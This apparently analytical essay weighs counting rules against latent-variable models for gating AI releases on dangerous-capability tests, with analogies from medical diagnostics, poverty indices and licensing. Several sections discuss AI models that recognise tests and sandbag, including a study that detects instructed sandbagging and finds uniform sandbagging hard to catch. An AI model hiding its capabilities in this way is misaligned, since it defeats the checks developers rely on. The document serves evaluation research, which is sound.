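When nearly all tests are correlated, the factor behind them may just be general ability. Zhu found that an AI model's position on the main factor was correlated with its release date, with an R² of 0.505. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a similar factor on an older leaderboard, where it was correlated with the number of parameters. A latent class model fitted to data like these could well separate old AI models from new ones, which is the risk described earlier.

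General ability is relevant to danger, but later models are more capable, so a factor that mostly reflects general progress adds little to what a developer already knows from the release date. It can also miss a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task. In a similar test, Zhu predicted scores on benchmarks of professional work and tool use from a model's other scores. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The extra factors helped with linear methods but not with methods based on decision trees. About a fifth of the variance was unexplained either way, and in a release gate, the effect of specialised biological training might appear only in that unexplained part.

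Zhu also removed the trend over time from every benchmark. The main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points. So even with 96 configurations, it's unclear how much of the factor is a trend over time. The configurations are also not fully independent, because they come from only 89 distinct models, some of which were run with different amounts of reasoning.

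Another problem is that a new frontier model is likely to be beyond the range of the models used for the fit. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination depend on the population of models used to estimate them and are not fixed properties of the questions. The usual data preparation also removes some of the most important questions. Both item response studies drop questions that every model answers in the same way, because these contain no information about differences between those models.

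Suppose a very hard task has a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 1 succeeds 1.8% of the time. If all 29 models in the fit have an ability of 1 or less, there is at least a 59% chance that none of them succeeds and the analyst drops the task. A new model with an ability of 3 would succeed half the time. A simple cutoff would flag the first success on such a task, which may be the result the developer most needs to notice.

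### One table, three explanations

The deepest problem is that the results do not show which models are dangerous, and a better table would not solve it. Suppose a developer had results for an unlimited number of AI models on the five tests in the running example. It would find that the models fall into two groups, with the first containing a tenth of them. Each test flags 80% of the models in the first group and 10% of those in the second. Within each group, the results of the five tests are independent.

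The first group appears to be dangerous. The second might contain some dangerous models as well as harmless ones, since dangerous models could produce the same results, perhaps by recognising the tests and hiding their abilities.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Share of dangerous models that look harmless on every test | Sensitivity of each test | Probability of danger after no flags | After three flags |
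|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 80% | 0.006% | 74% |
| 12.5% | 20% | 66% | 2.8% | 74% |
| 20% | 50% | 45% | 11% | 77% |

All three predict the same share of models with every pattern of results, so checking their fit cannot distinguish them. Neither more models nor more tests that the hidden models can also fool would help. The probability of danger after three flags is nearly the same in all three, but the probability after no flags, which a developer would rely on to clear a model, ranges from almost nothing to one in nine.

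Statisticians met this problem with medical diagnostic tests. The earliest latent class models for these tests, from 1980, assumed independent errors. Vacek showed in 1985 how correlated errors distort the estimates and extended the model to allow for them. Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed the random-effects version in 1996. Statisticians could use these models to describe shared errors, but they still had to know which description was right.

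Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, work out the formulas for three tests and show how the estimates depend on the associations between results. They conclude that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when errors are not independent. For example, suppose three tests have the usual error rates, and the first two have a within-class correlation of 0.3. An analyst who knows that 10% of models are dangerous, but assumes independent errors, works backwards from how often each pair of tests agrees.

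| Test | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True false-alarm rate | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 80% | 98% | 10% | 8% |
| Third | 80% | 66% | 10% | 12% |

The two tests that share errors look excellent because they agree with each other, and the independent test looks poor because it agrees with them less. A weighted count based on these estimates would give each of the first two tests more than twice the weight of the third, even though once one of them has raised a flag, a flag from the other adds less evidence than a flag from an independent test.

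Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that, with a small number of tests, an analyst may be unable to choose between dependence structures by comparing how well they fit, even though the wrong one biases the estimated sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. This difficulty is typical with ten tests or fewer, according to a review of the work by Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) in *Latent Class Analysis*, and few release gates have more than ten tests for a single threat.

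Koukounari and colleagues also compared several structures on real data, including five test results for each of 258 Ugandan children who might have had schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. One model assumed independent errors. Another assumed that the tests always classify some healthy and some infected children correctly. The first estimated that 47% of the children were infected and that a urine test gave false positives in 20% of healthy children. The second put these figures at 52% and 12%. The statistical check didn't reject either model at the usual 5% level. These differences are not large compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and for 220 adults in Ghana the two models nearly agreed, so the choice of structure doesn't always matter. But fit alone can't reveal when it does. (The study also used a random-effects model, but Cerullo and colleagues found a coding error that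 stopped it from capturing shared errors.)

More flexible models make the problem worse. With five tests, giving every pair its own correlation in each group raises the number of unknowns from 11 to 31. That equals the number of independent shares, leaving none to check the assumptions. Cerullo and colleagues fit this kind of model with priors, partly because it is hard to estimate from the data alone when the sample is small. The estimates then depend partly on the priors.

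The safest way to choose a dependence structure is from knowledge of how the tests work, as Okkaoglu and colleagues also advise. Pepe and Janes say the structure must rest partly on a clear definition of the disease and on the biology behind the results. For a release gate, the equivalents would be a precise capability threshold and an account of why a dangerous model might pass each test. Unlabelled scores can't replace that knowledge, since they identify none of the inputs to Pollanen's model. Pollanen adds that a factor fitted to a mixed group of models doesn't necessarily measure how well the dangerous ones evade the tests.

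### Looking for models that hold back

Whole test scores can't distinguish a dangerous model that hides its capabilities from a harmless one, but answers to individual questions sometimes can. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by telling language models, in a hidden instruction, that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. In these refusal benchmarks, holding back meant refusing more than usual, while in a capability test it would mean failing more than usual.

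A person-fit statistic compares a model's answers with those expected at its estimated ability. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones gets an improbable result even if its total score is ordinary. The researchers set the threshold to flag 10% of models that were not sandbagging, and ran about 30 trials of each kind of sandbagging.

- When the model was cautious only in its weakest category of harm, the statistic caught 90% of runs.
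- When it was cautious only after a trigger phrase, the statistic caught 97%.
- When it was cautious on every question, the statistic caught just 35%, and only about 20% with two of the three versions of the instruction.

Uniform caution is hard to catch because it produces the same pattern as a model that is simply stricter. A second check, which compares the model's ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate for the same model, caught 84% of the uniform runs. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind.

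A developer testing a new model has no earlier estimate of its ability, and the previous model's ability is a poor substitute because the new model is supposed to be different. The developer could test checkpoints from earlier in the training run and look for an unexplained fall in ability, but this works only if the early checkpoints were not already sandbagging. The experiment also used instructions, not training, to make models sandbag, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say it does not show that these checks would catch a model trained to evade them. The checks are therefore useful against selective sandbagging, but a model that sandbagged evenly from the start could still look harmless.

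### What could serve as the truth

Medical researchers deal with missing labels by giving some patients a much better test. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd later found that if even a small percentage of patients get a definitive diagnosis, the estimated error rates hardly depend on how the tests are assumed to be related. Developers would benefit in the same way if they could establish the true status of some AI models.

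Developers would have to choose carefully which models to study. A developer is most likely to pay for an expensive study when a model already looks dangerous, but the uncertainty is about models that look harmless. Under the second explanation in the earlier table, 2.8% of models with no flags are dangerous, so a developer would have to study about 106 such models to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is dangerous.

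A definitive test would also have to exist. The closest to one is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which asked novices to grow human cells, assemble two rings of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. These core tasks were completed by 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of experience with the laboratory methods involved. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

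The difference in completion was not significant (P = 0.759), but other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

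This result is hard to turn into a label because participants with AI could switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and two new models became available during the study. The trial therefore gives some evidence about the help available in mid-2025, but none about whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. Even if each participant had used just one model, someone would have to decide how much help counts as dangerous, and a 1.4-fold increase could be above or below that threshold.

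The trial is also a weak test of that help. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. If a doubling counts as dangerous and the trial has a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67. A clean result on one test in the running example multiplies them by 0.22, so on these figures the supposed gold standard gives weaker evidence of safety than the tests it would be used to check.

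The trial could overstate the real danger because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But it could also understate the danger, because participants were novices at using AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

Separate trials for each model would become impractical. Even under the original, optimistic completion rates, the researchers needed about 75 people in each group. Testing ten AI models against one shared control group would take 825 people for eight weeks, and the developer might have a newer model by then.

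Ten labels would still be far too few to prove that a gate works. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of dangerous models, a developer would have to test it on 59 models known to be dangerous and catch every one. Certifying a gate to Pollanen's target of 99% precision, with 100 bad models for each good one, would take about 221,000 known bad models if the gate is chosen from 20 candidates and keeps at least 30% of the good models.

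Developers can also create their own labelled cases, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, by taking a model known to be capable and instructing it to fail. Such cases can show which tests one kind of sandbagging defeats, but not how common sandbagging is or whether a model would do it the same way without being instructed to.

### What a count leaves unsaid

A developer can count flags without estimating anything, but the count's error rates depend on the same unknowns. Under the three explanations in the earlier table, a rule that holds back models with two or more flags out of five would miss 0.7%, 19% or 46% of dangerous models. The developer would see the same flags and make the same decisions in each case, so it couldn't tell which figure was right.

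Counting does avoid some mistakes. It doesn't give two tests more weight because they share errors, as the fitted model did in the example with three tests, and it doesn't produce a probability of 0.006% that people might take as a measurement.

On the other hand, a developer using a latent-variable model can change an assumption and see how much the answer moves. In the table, the estimates for models with clean results were the most sensitive to the assumptions. That sensitivity can change the release decision. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false hold, holding at two flags is the best rule under the first two explanations. Under the third, even a model with no flags has an 11% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should not release any model based on these five tests alone.

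## Which method did better where both were tried?

There appears to be no published comparison of counting and latent-variable methods on dangerous-capability evaluations, but researchers have compared similar methods in other fields. The closest match to a k-of-n gate is a simulation about poverty, in which counting did better.

### A win for counting

*A comparison of the Alkire-Foster method and a Markov random field approach* (2025) tested the dual-cutoff rule and a Markov random field on a synthetic population of 50,000 people, each with ten yes-or-no indicators of deprivation. A Markov random field links the indicators directly and can be equivalent to a latent-variable model.

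The dual-cutoff rule classified 89.5% of people correctly, and the Markov random field 75.4%. The rule produced fewer misses but more false alarms. The two methods agreed on 65% of people, and in most of the remaining cases the rule classified someone as poor and the random field did not.

In a simulation, the researchers decide who is truly poor, and that choice can determine which method does better. The study's abstract does not explain how they decided. If they defined people as poor when they had enough deprivations, the dual-cutoff rule was close to the definition and almost certain to do better. If they instead gave each person a hidden status and generated correlated deprivations from it, a method that models correlation had a better chance.

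The random field's accuracy also depends on the rule the researchers used to turn its probabilities into verdicts. A bad rule would lower the accuracy even if the graph described the correlations perfectly.

### Two methods that almost never failed together

The three percentages contain more information than they seem to. Each verdict is either poor or not poor, so the methods disagree about a person exactly when one of them is wrong. If both accuracies refer to the same truth, then

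share they disagree on = 10.5% + 24.6% − 2 × (share both get wrong)

The two methods can disagree on at most 35.1% of people, so they must agree on at least 64.9%. The reported agreement is 65%, which implies that both methods misclassified only 0.05% of people, or 25 out of 50,000. Rounding could raise this to about 0.35%, or 175 people. If their errors had been independent, both methods would have misclassified 1,290 people.

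This is odd, because the methods used the same ten indicators, so both should tend to misclassify a poor person with few deprivations. But a lenient cutoff and a strict cutoff on the same scale would produce this result. The lenient one would mostly err by counting people as poor who aren't, and the strict one by missing people who are, so the two would rarely be wrong about the same person.

The five tests in the running example show the same thing with counting rules alone. The table compares a rule with k = 2 to one with k = 4.

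| Share of models that are dangerous | Accuracy with k = 2 | Accuracy with k = 4 | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.6% | 97.3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 96.3% | 84.2% | 0.4% |

The two gates almost never fail on the same model. Even with the same tests and method, which gate looks better depends on how common dangerous models are. The poverty result may therefore show only that the lenient cutoff suited that population.

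If the simulation worked this way, about 35% of people fell between the two cutoffs, and about 70% of those people were truly poor. The strict method would still have been better for anyone who considered a false alarm more than about 2.3 times as bad as a miss. The figures are also compatible with a random field that classified almost nobody as poor, because if 24.6% of the population was poor, a rule that classified nobody as poor would also have been right 75.4% of the time.

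The very small number of shared errors also suggests that few people had indicators that badly misrepresented their status. That would be expected if the researchers computed true poverty from the indicators. A developer can't expect capability tests to be as reliable, because a dangerous model may fail them for reasons such as weak elicitation.

### Comparing whole curves

A fair comparison would try every cutoff for both methods and plot each method's share of misses against its share of false alarms. The method with the lower curve is better unless the curves cross, in which case the answer depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

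In the earlier example with two accurate tests and three weak ones, each plain count in the table can be replaced by a weighted count that makes fewer errors of both kinds.

| Plain count | Misses | False alarms | Weighted count that holds | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 3.5% | 30.3% | Any accurate flag, or all three weak ones | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| k = 3 | 18.5% | 6.7% | Both accurate flags, or one and at least two weak ones | 15.3% | 4.9% |
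| k = 4 | 51.6% | 0.70% | Both accurate flags and at least one weak one | 40.1% | 0.66% |

The plain count in the first row had fewer misses than the weighted count in the second, but more false alarms. The poverty study's abstract describes its two methods in these terms, but here that comparison alone would hide a clear advantage for the weights.

A method could have the better area under the curve, a summary researchers often use, and still be worse for release decisions, because a gate operates at the end of the curve where misses are rare. The simulation would also have to generate the truth in several ways: from a count, from a hidden status with independent errors, and from a hidden status with shared errors. The developer could then see which results depended on how the researchers defined the truth.

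Disagreement between methods, such as the 30% or so between Permanyer and Riffe's rules and counts, can't replace a truth to compare them with.

### The dispute over a Latin American index

Poverty researchers disagree about whether a count needs an underlying latent-variable model. María Emma Santos and Pablo Villatoro used the Alkire-Foster method to build a Multidimensional Poverty Index for Latin America, covering 17 countries at two points in time. The index had 13 indicators in five dimensions: housing, basic services, living standards, education, and employment with social protection.

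Héctor Nájera Catalán and David Gordon tested the index on 12 surveys from six of the countries. They treated poverty as a hidden cause of deprivations, so they expected the indicators to be correlated. They first checked the index's reliability, the share of variation in its scores that comes from what the indicators have in common. They estimated this with a coefficient called omega and required a value of at least 0.8.

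| Country | Omega, first survey | Omega, second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.71 (2005) | 0.60 (2012) |
| Bolivia | 0.68 (2003) | 0.76 (2012) |
| Brazil | 0.62 (2005) | 0.57 (2012) |
| Chile | 0.58 (2003) | 0.33 (2011) |
| Mexico | 0.81 (2004) | 0.69 (2012) |
| Uruguay | 0.67 (2005) | 0.54 (2012) |

Only the first Mexican survey reached the minimum. Low reliability makes verdicts on individual households unstable. If scores follow a bell curve and the poverty line is at the median, two equally good versions of an index with a reliability of 0.8 would agree on about 80% of households. With a reliability of 0.33, they would agree on 61%, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Nájera Catalán's simulation study, *Reliability, Population Classification and Weighting in Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2018), suggests that current unreliable indexes misclassify more than 10% of people.

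In an item response model, adult schooling, employment and housing tenure tended to distinguish poorly between the poor and everyone else. For employment, this may be because some people who are out of work can afford not to have a job.

Nájera Catalán and Gordon also checked whether the five dimensions and their weights matched the correlations in the surveys. They required a score of at least 0.90 on a common measure of fit, and the index's structure reached it in one of the 12 surveys. They concluded that a single dimension fitted better, but their figures give little support for that. When they let the data determine the weights, the five-dimension model scored better on this measure than the one-dimension model in nine of the 12 surveys, though neither fitted well in most of them.

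In their published reply, *The Importance of Reliability in the Multidimensional Poverty Index for Latin America*, Santos and Villatoro (2020) rejected the charge that the index is unreliable. They regard it as a direct measure of poverty and see "no formal construct that needs to be confirmed". On this view, bad housing and missed schooling belong in the index because both are deprivations, whether or not they tend to occur together. They had also tested the stability of their results by bootstrapping, recalculating them on many random resamples of the survey.

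In *Reply to Santos and Colleagues*, Gordon and Nájera Catalán (2019) answer that bootstrapping shows only how much a poverty rate might vary because of sampling. They are right, because resampling the answers will not reveal that a survey question misclassifies the same households every time. They also ask why the index has dimensions, and weights based on them, if the indicators do not need to measure those dimensions.

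The two sides were testing different claims. In *What we talk about when we talk about measurement in poverty research*, Huffman Espinosa and Nájera Catalán (2024) accept that the statistical evidence will persuade only people who assume that poverty causes the deprivations, and that Alkire and Foster's approach can work as a tool for monitoring goals. They object to calling the result a measurement without a model of how the data relate to poverty. Nájera Catalán took part in the dispute, but this seems a fair account of it.

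Despite the criticism, the United Nations' economic commission for the region again used Alkire and Foster's method in 2026, for a Latin American index with four dimensions. Mancero and Villatoro's *Multidimensional poverty index for Latin America* chooses the indicators on the basis of human rights and people's capabilities. Its annex examines how country rankings change with the poverty cutoff and how much the indicators overlap. These checks help show whether the index is stable, but not whether it classifies the right people as poor.

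Santos and Villatoro's defence would not help most developers, since a count can be wrong about whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

The critics' reliability standard doesn't transfer well either. For n equally correlated tests with a correlation of r, reliability is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The five tests in the running example have a correlation of 0.31 across all candidates, so their reliability is 0.69. They would fail the 0.8 standard, although a gate with k = 3 misclassifies only 13.5 models in 1,000. If a common cause hides 15% of dangerous models from every test, reliability rises to 0.76 because the tests fail on the same models, but misses also rise, from 5.8 to 15.2 per 1,000 candidates.

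### Votes and estimated weights

Machine-learning researchers can compare methods on tasks with known answers, which poverty researchers rarely have. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate clinicians' error rates from their conflicting assessments when nobody knows the right answer. Machine-learning researchers later used the same idea to combine labels from paid online workers and from simple programs. They call such a model a label model and usually compare it with a majority vote, which is a counting rule with k just above half.

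These methods have more recently been applied to panels of AI judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran tests with six judges. The Ising model with separate links for each group made 18% to 44% fewer errors, depending on the task, than a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent.

The weighted vote could give some judges more weight than others, so the improvement came from modelling how the judges' errors depended on one another. This is good evidence that shared errors matter in practice, but it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by replacing equal weights with estimated ones.

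A hypothetical example shows how a label model can fail. Suppose five judges assess statements that are equally likely to be true or false. Two err independently and are each right 85% of the time. The other three are copies of one AI model under different names, so they always agree, and they are right 70% of the time.

A majority vote always follows the three copies and is right 70% of the time. A label model that assumes independence is also right 70% of the time, because it equates the copies' perfect agreement with perfect accuracy and always follows them. It also reports near certainty. A label model that treats the copies as one judge follows the two better judges when they agree and uses the copies to break ties, and it is right 90% of the time.

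Estimated weights therefore help when the judges differ in quality and the analyst models the dependence between them roughly correctly. They also need far more data than a developer is likely to have. With results for 20 AI models, two of them dangerous, a developer could only estimate a test's sensitivity as 0%, 50% or 100%, even if it knew which two were dangerous.

### Pass rules in professional licensing

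Licensing bodies make a decision more like a release decision, since they combine several exams into one verdict on a person. To become a certified public accountant in the United States, a candidate must pass each of four exam sections, which is the union rule in another form. The traditional Uniform Bar Examination for American lawyers adds up the scores on its parts, so a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another.

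It is hard to tell from licensing records which rule is better. A licensing body can follow the careers of the people it passes, but it can't learn how the people it rejects would have done, because they never practise. A calculation can at least show what the answer depends on.

Suppose a candidate takes four exams, and each score has random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. Competent candidates have a true level of 80 in every subject. One rule requires an average of at least 75, and the other requires at least 64.7 on every exam, a mark chosen so that both rules pass the same share of competent candidates.

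| Candidate | True levels | Passes on the average | Passes every exam | Passes every exam, with one resit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 80 in all four | 89% | 89% | 99.7% |
| Weak throughout | 70 in all four | 11% | 31% | 77% |
| Weak in one subject | 80 in three, 60 in one | 50% | 26% | 48% |

Averaging exam scores is much better at stopping candidates who are slightly weak in everything, because random errors tend to cancel out. Requiring a pass on every exam is better at stopping candidates with one serious gap, which a good average can hide. An AI model that is dangerous in only one way resembles the candidate with one serious gap. If the danger comes from broad ability that raises every score a little, averaging works better.

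In the last column, allowing one resit per exam more than doubles the pass rate of candidates who are weak throughout. A developer that reruns a flagged test and keeps the clean result gives its model a resit. If errors in the two runs are independent, a test that detects 80% of dangerous models would then detect only 64%.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

The results on AI judges apply most directly inside a single evaluation. A developer may have thousands of answers from one model and several graders judging whether each answer gives real help with a weapon. Experts can check a sample of these answers, and the developer can use that sample to compare a majority vote with a label model. Better grading would make the evaluation's score more accurate.

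Judging a whole AI model is a different problem from grading its answers. Even thousands of answers from one model give the developer only one case. If the model recognises the test and holds back throughout, its score will be too low even if the graders judge every answer correctly. Judges in a panel assess many items of the same kind, so their past error rates are a reasonable guide to their next verdict. But a new AI model may differ from earlier ones in the abilities that affect the tests, so the tests' past error rates may be a worse guide.

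Developers have the same problem with records as the licensing bodies. If a developer holds back a harmless model, it may never learn that the alarm was false. A dangerous model that it releases may cause no visible harm for a long time, either because nobody tries to misuse it or because other safeguards work. Release records will therefore tend to undercount both kinds of error, and a developer that compared two gates by their known mistakes could easily prefer the worse one.

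## How could a gate use both methods, and how would it be checked?

A developer can use both methods in one gate. It can base the release decision on published counts and use a latent-variable model to look for mistakes in them.

### Counts inside pathways

In this design, each threat (biological, cyber and autonomy) has its own gate, and any one of them can hold the release. This increases false holds. If each of the three gates wrongly holds 5% of harmless models and their errors are independent, together they wrongly hold about 14%.

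For each threat, the developer lists the pathways to harm and joins their steps with "and" and "or", as in the requirement sets described earlier. The developer counts flags only among tests of the same step, so a flag for writing phishing emails cannot make up for a missing flag for moving through a network.

The developer must also state a k for each step. In the earlier cyber threat, an attacker must either phish and move through a network, or find and exploit flaws in servers. Suppose each step has three independent tests with the usual rates of 80% detection and 10% false alarms. The table compares a dangerous model that has only the first pair of abilities with a harmless one that can only write phishing emails and find server flaws.

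| Flags needed for each step | Dangerous model released | Harmless model held |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1.5% | 47% |
| 2 of 3 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 74% | 0.1% |

A high k causes more misses here because the gate has to detect every step of a pathway. If these were the only two kinds of model and a miss were 20 times as bad as a false hold, k = 1 would be better than k = 2 whenever there was more than about one dangerous model for every nine harmless ones.

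*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead joins the steps with a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. The network can represent pathways that tend to succeed or fail together, and it combines test data with expert judgement. But the developer has to supply many more probabilities, and a reader can't trace the verdict as easily.

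### What the latent-variable model adds

The developer would first use the latent-variable model to find redundant tests. Suppose two of the three phishing tests are copies of each other. With k = 2, their shared result decides the step, regardless of the third test. The chance of detecting the ability falls from 90% to 80%, and the chance of a false alarm on that step rises from 3% to 10%. The developer should replace one of the copies or count the pair as one test.

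A developer can also use the model to propose weights when some tests are much more accurate than others, and to flag unusual score patterns for people to examine. New weights should apply only from the next candidate, because a developer that changes them after seeing the results can choose the verdict.

A high probability of danger can send a model to review, but a low one can't release a model held under the counting rule. This is because the estimates for models with few flags were the most sensitive to untestable assumptions. The asymmetry makes the gate stricter overall, so the developer should include the extra holds when calculating the false-alarm rate.

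### One invented model

Suppose a developer has set k = 2 for every step. Its new model has no flags in biology and one in autonomy, so it passes those two gates. The cyber results are less clear.

| Step | Flags out of three | Step met? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing phishing emails | 3 | Yes |
| Moving through a network | 1 | No |
| Finding flaws in servers | 2 | Yes |
| Exploiting those flaws | 1 | No |

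The model was flagged on seven of its 12 tests, so a rule that blocked any model flagged on at least half of its tests would stop its release. The pathway gate would allow the release because neither pathway is complete.

The developer then computes the probability that the model can complete at least one pathway. If each ability independently has a 10% chance of being present before testing, the probability is 7%. If each starts at 50%, which may be more realistic for a frontier model, it is 47%. Both results are above 4.8%, the level at which a hold is justified if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false hold, so the model goes to review.

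The single flag on exploiting flaws also looks odd, because the AI model succeeded at the hardest of the three tasks but failed the two easier ones. If a separate Rasch model gave the tasks difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and a discrimination of 2, an AI model that succeeded at exactly one task would have only a 1.6% chance of having succeeded at the hardest, whatever its ability.

Reviewers read the logs and find that a software fault ended both easier tasks early. The developer repairs the fault and reruns the tasks, and the model succeeds at one. The model now has two flags for exploiting flaws, which completes the second pathway, so the developer holds the release.

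The original flag stands throughout, so a rerun cannot clear it. Reruns that can only add flags raise the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 10% false-alarm rate has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in two independent runs. The developer should therefore rerun a test only for reasons it listed in advance, such as a software fault.

The gate also needs a rule for reviews that find nothing wrong. One option is to hold the model unless a named person publishes a reason for releasing it. Without such a rule, the developer would again have to weigh the evidence by judgement in the cases where the two methods disagree.

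### Choosing a gate under uncertainty

These calculations assume error rates that a real developer would not know, so Pollanen proposes a robust way to choose k. The developer uses data to build a set of plausible values for the error rates, the correlation within each class and the ratio of dangerous to harmless models. The set must contain the true values with a stated probability, such as 95%. For each k, the developer finds the lowest precision (the harmless share of released models) that any values in the set would produce. The developer then picks the most lenient gate whose lowest precision meets the target.

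In the earlier example with 500 checkpoints and 12 tests, suppose the set contains two possible correlations, 0.2 and 0.4, and the target precision is 60%. If the developer knew the correlation was 0.2, it could choose k = 2, which gives a precision of 79%. But k = 2 gives only 40% at a correlation of 0.4, so the robust choice is k = 1, with a worst-case precision of 62%. If the target were 90%, no gate would qualify.

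Pollanen calls a grid of plausible guesses a sensitivity analysis, which becomes a guarantee only if the developer can justify its coverage. That is hard when dangerous models may look harmless on the tests. The three explanations of the five-test results discussed earlier fit the data equally well, so the grid has to include all three. In one of them, half of dangerous models look harmless on every test and even the union rule has a precision of only 89%, so no gate based on those tests could guarantee 90%.

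### Certifying a gate from labelled models

Pollanen's second method needs no assumptions about how the tests' errors are related. It needs models whose status is already known:

1. The developer fixes the tests, their cutoffs and a shortlist of gates without using the validation data.
2. It runs the tests on labelled models that are representative of those the gate will face.
3. For each gate, it calculates an upper bound U on the share of dangerous models released and a lower bound L on the share of harmless models released. Both come from the exact binomial formula.
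4. It combines them into a lower bound on precision, L / (L + ΩU), where Ω is the number of dangerous models for every harmless one.

If the gate releases none of N dangerous models, U is 1 − ε^(1/N), where ε is the permitted chance that this bound is wrong. A shortlist of 20 gates has 40 bounds, so to keep the total chance of error at 5%, ε must be 0.05/40, or 0.00125.

With Ω at 100, a gate that keeps at least 30% of harmless models reaches 99% precision only if U is at most about 0.00003. Showing that U is this low requires testing about 221,000 dangerous models, as mentioned earlier, with none getting through. If the gate keeps only 9.7% of harmless models, the test requires about 682,000.

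A developer that judges one finished model at a time needs far less test data. It would need to test its gate on 44 dangerous models to show 99% precision, or 454 to show 99.9%, if one candidate in ten is dangerous and the developer has fixed in advance a single gate that keeps at least 90% of harmless models.

A developer with four candidate models a year, one in ten of them dangerous, would need 110 years to collect even 44 dangerous models. It could test hundreds of checkpoints from its training runs, but Pollanen warns that checkpoints from one run are correlated and do not automatically count as independent observations. Pooling models from many years helps only if the gate's error rates stay the same. The developer also cannot recalculate the bound after each new model and stop as soon as it passes, because the formula is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

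### Weaker evidence

Researchers can train a capable model to fail instead of instructing it to. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a property researchers want to study. A developer could train one model to be good at a safe stand-in for a dangerous task, then train a copy to hide that ability. The developer would know the right verdict on the copy because it had seen what the original can do.

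If a gate caught all 20 such copies, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 14%. That bound applies only to models whose capabilities are hidden in the same ways. Twenty copies of one base model made with one training method may provide little more evidence than a single copy. The developer should vary the base models and training methods, and keep some methods secret from the team that designs the gate.

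Older models can help estimate a gate's false-hold rate. If a gate released all 30 older models known to be harmless, the upper bound on that rate would be about 10%. But most older models are far below the capability threshold and therefore easy to clear, and years of use without visible harm are weak evidence that they were harmless.

A developer can use evidence like this to defend a narrow claim, such as that its gate caught every model trained by three named methods to hide an ability, but not to estimate the gate's miss rate for the next frontier model.

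### Gaming the gate

One simple way for a developer to cheat is to add tests that the model easily clears. Under a rule that holds a model when at least half of its tests flag it, a model with three flags out of six must be held. If the developer adds four easy tests, the model has three flags out of ten and can be released.

Fixing k as a number of flags prevents this. But a growing list of tests produces more false alarms, so the developer will sometimes have good reason to raise k. It should then publish the verdict under both the old and the new list.

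A developer could game a pathway by splitting it into more steps. With three tests per step and k = 2, going from two steps to four lowers the chance of detecting a model with every ability from 80% to 64%. A developer that adds a step should have to show that an attacker needs it.

The four easy tests would not change the estimate from a correctly fitted latent-variable model, because dangerous and harmless AI models both clear them. Near-duplicate tests are a bigger problem. In the running example, an AI model with three flags out of five has a 74% chance of being dangerous. If the developer adds four copies of a test that came back clean and treats them as independent, the estimated probability falls to 0.7%.

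The developer can also choose assumptions that favor release. With the same three flags, lowering the assumed share of dangerous models from 10% to 1% cuts the estimated probability that this model is dangerous from 74% to 20%.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) shows how much such settings can matter. Its overall score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s measures safety, c measures general capability and the user chooses the weight w. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets 90 when w is 0, 60 when w is 0.5 and 40 when w is 1. The user can also score each test item by its average result or its worst one. Adjustable settings are useful for exploring the evidence, but a developer using such a dashboard as a release gate would have to fix them before testing.

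### Drift

An item response model usually sets the average ability of the models in the fit to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the scale shifts when the developer refits it with new models. Suppose the developer holds back any model above 1, and an existing model is at 1.5. Adding several stronger models then raises the average to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.2. The existing model moves to (1.5 − 0.8)/1.2, or 0.58, and falls below the cutoff although nothing about it has changed.

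Converting the cutoff in the same way moves it to 0.17 and leaves the verdict unchanged. For this conversion, the developer needs an anchor, such as a set of tests whose difficulties it keeps fixed. If the answers to those tests leak into training data, the anchor fails and new models will look more able than they are.

Refitting can also change the estimated error rates and weights, and converting the scale will not undo those changes. Before adopting a new fit, the developer should rerun past decisions with it and publish any that change.

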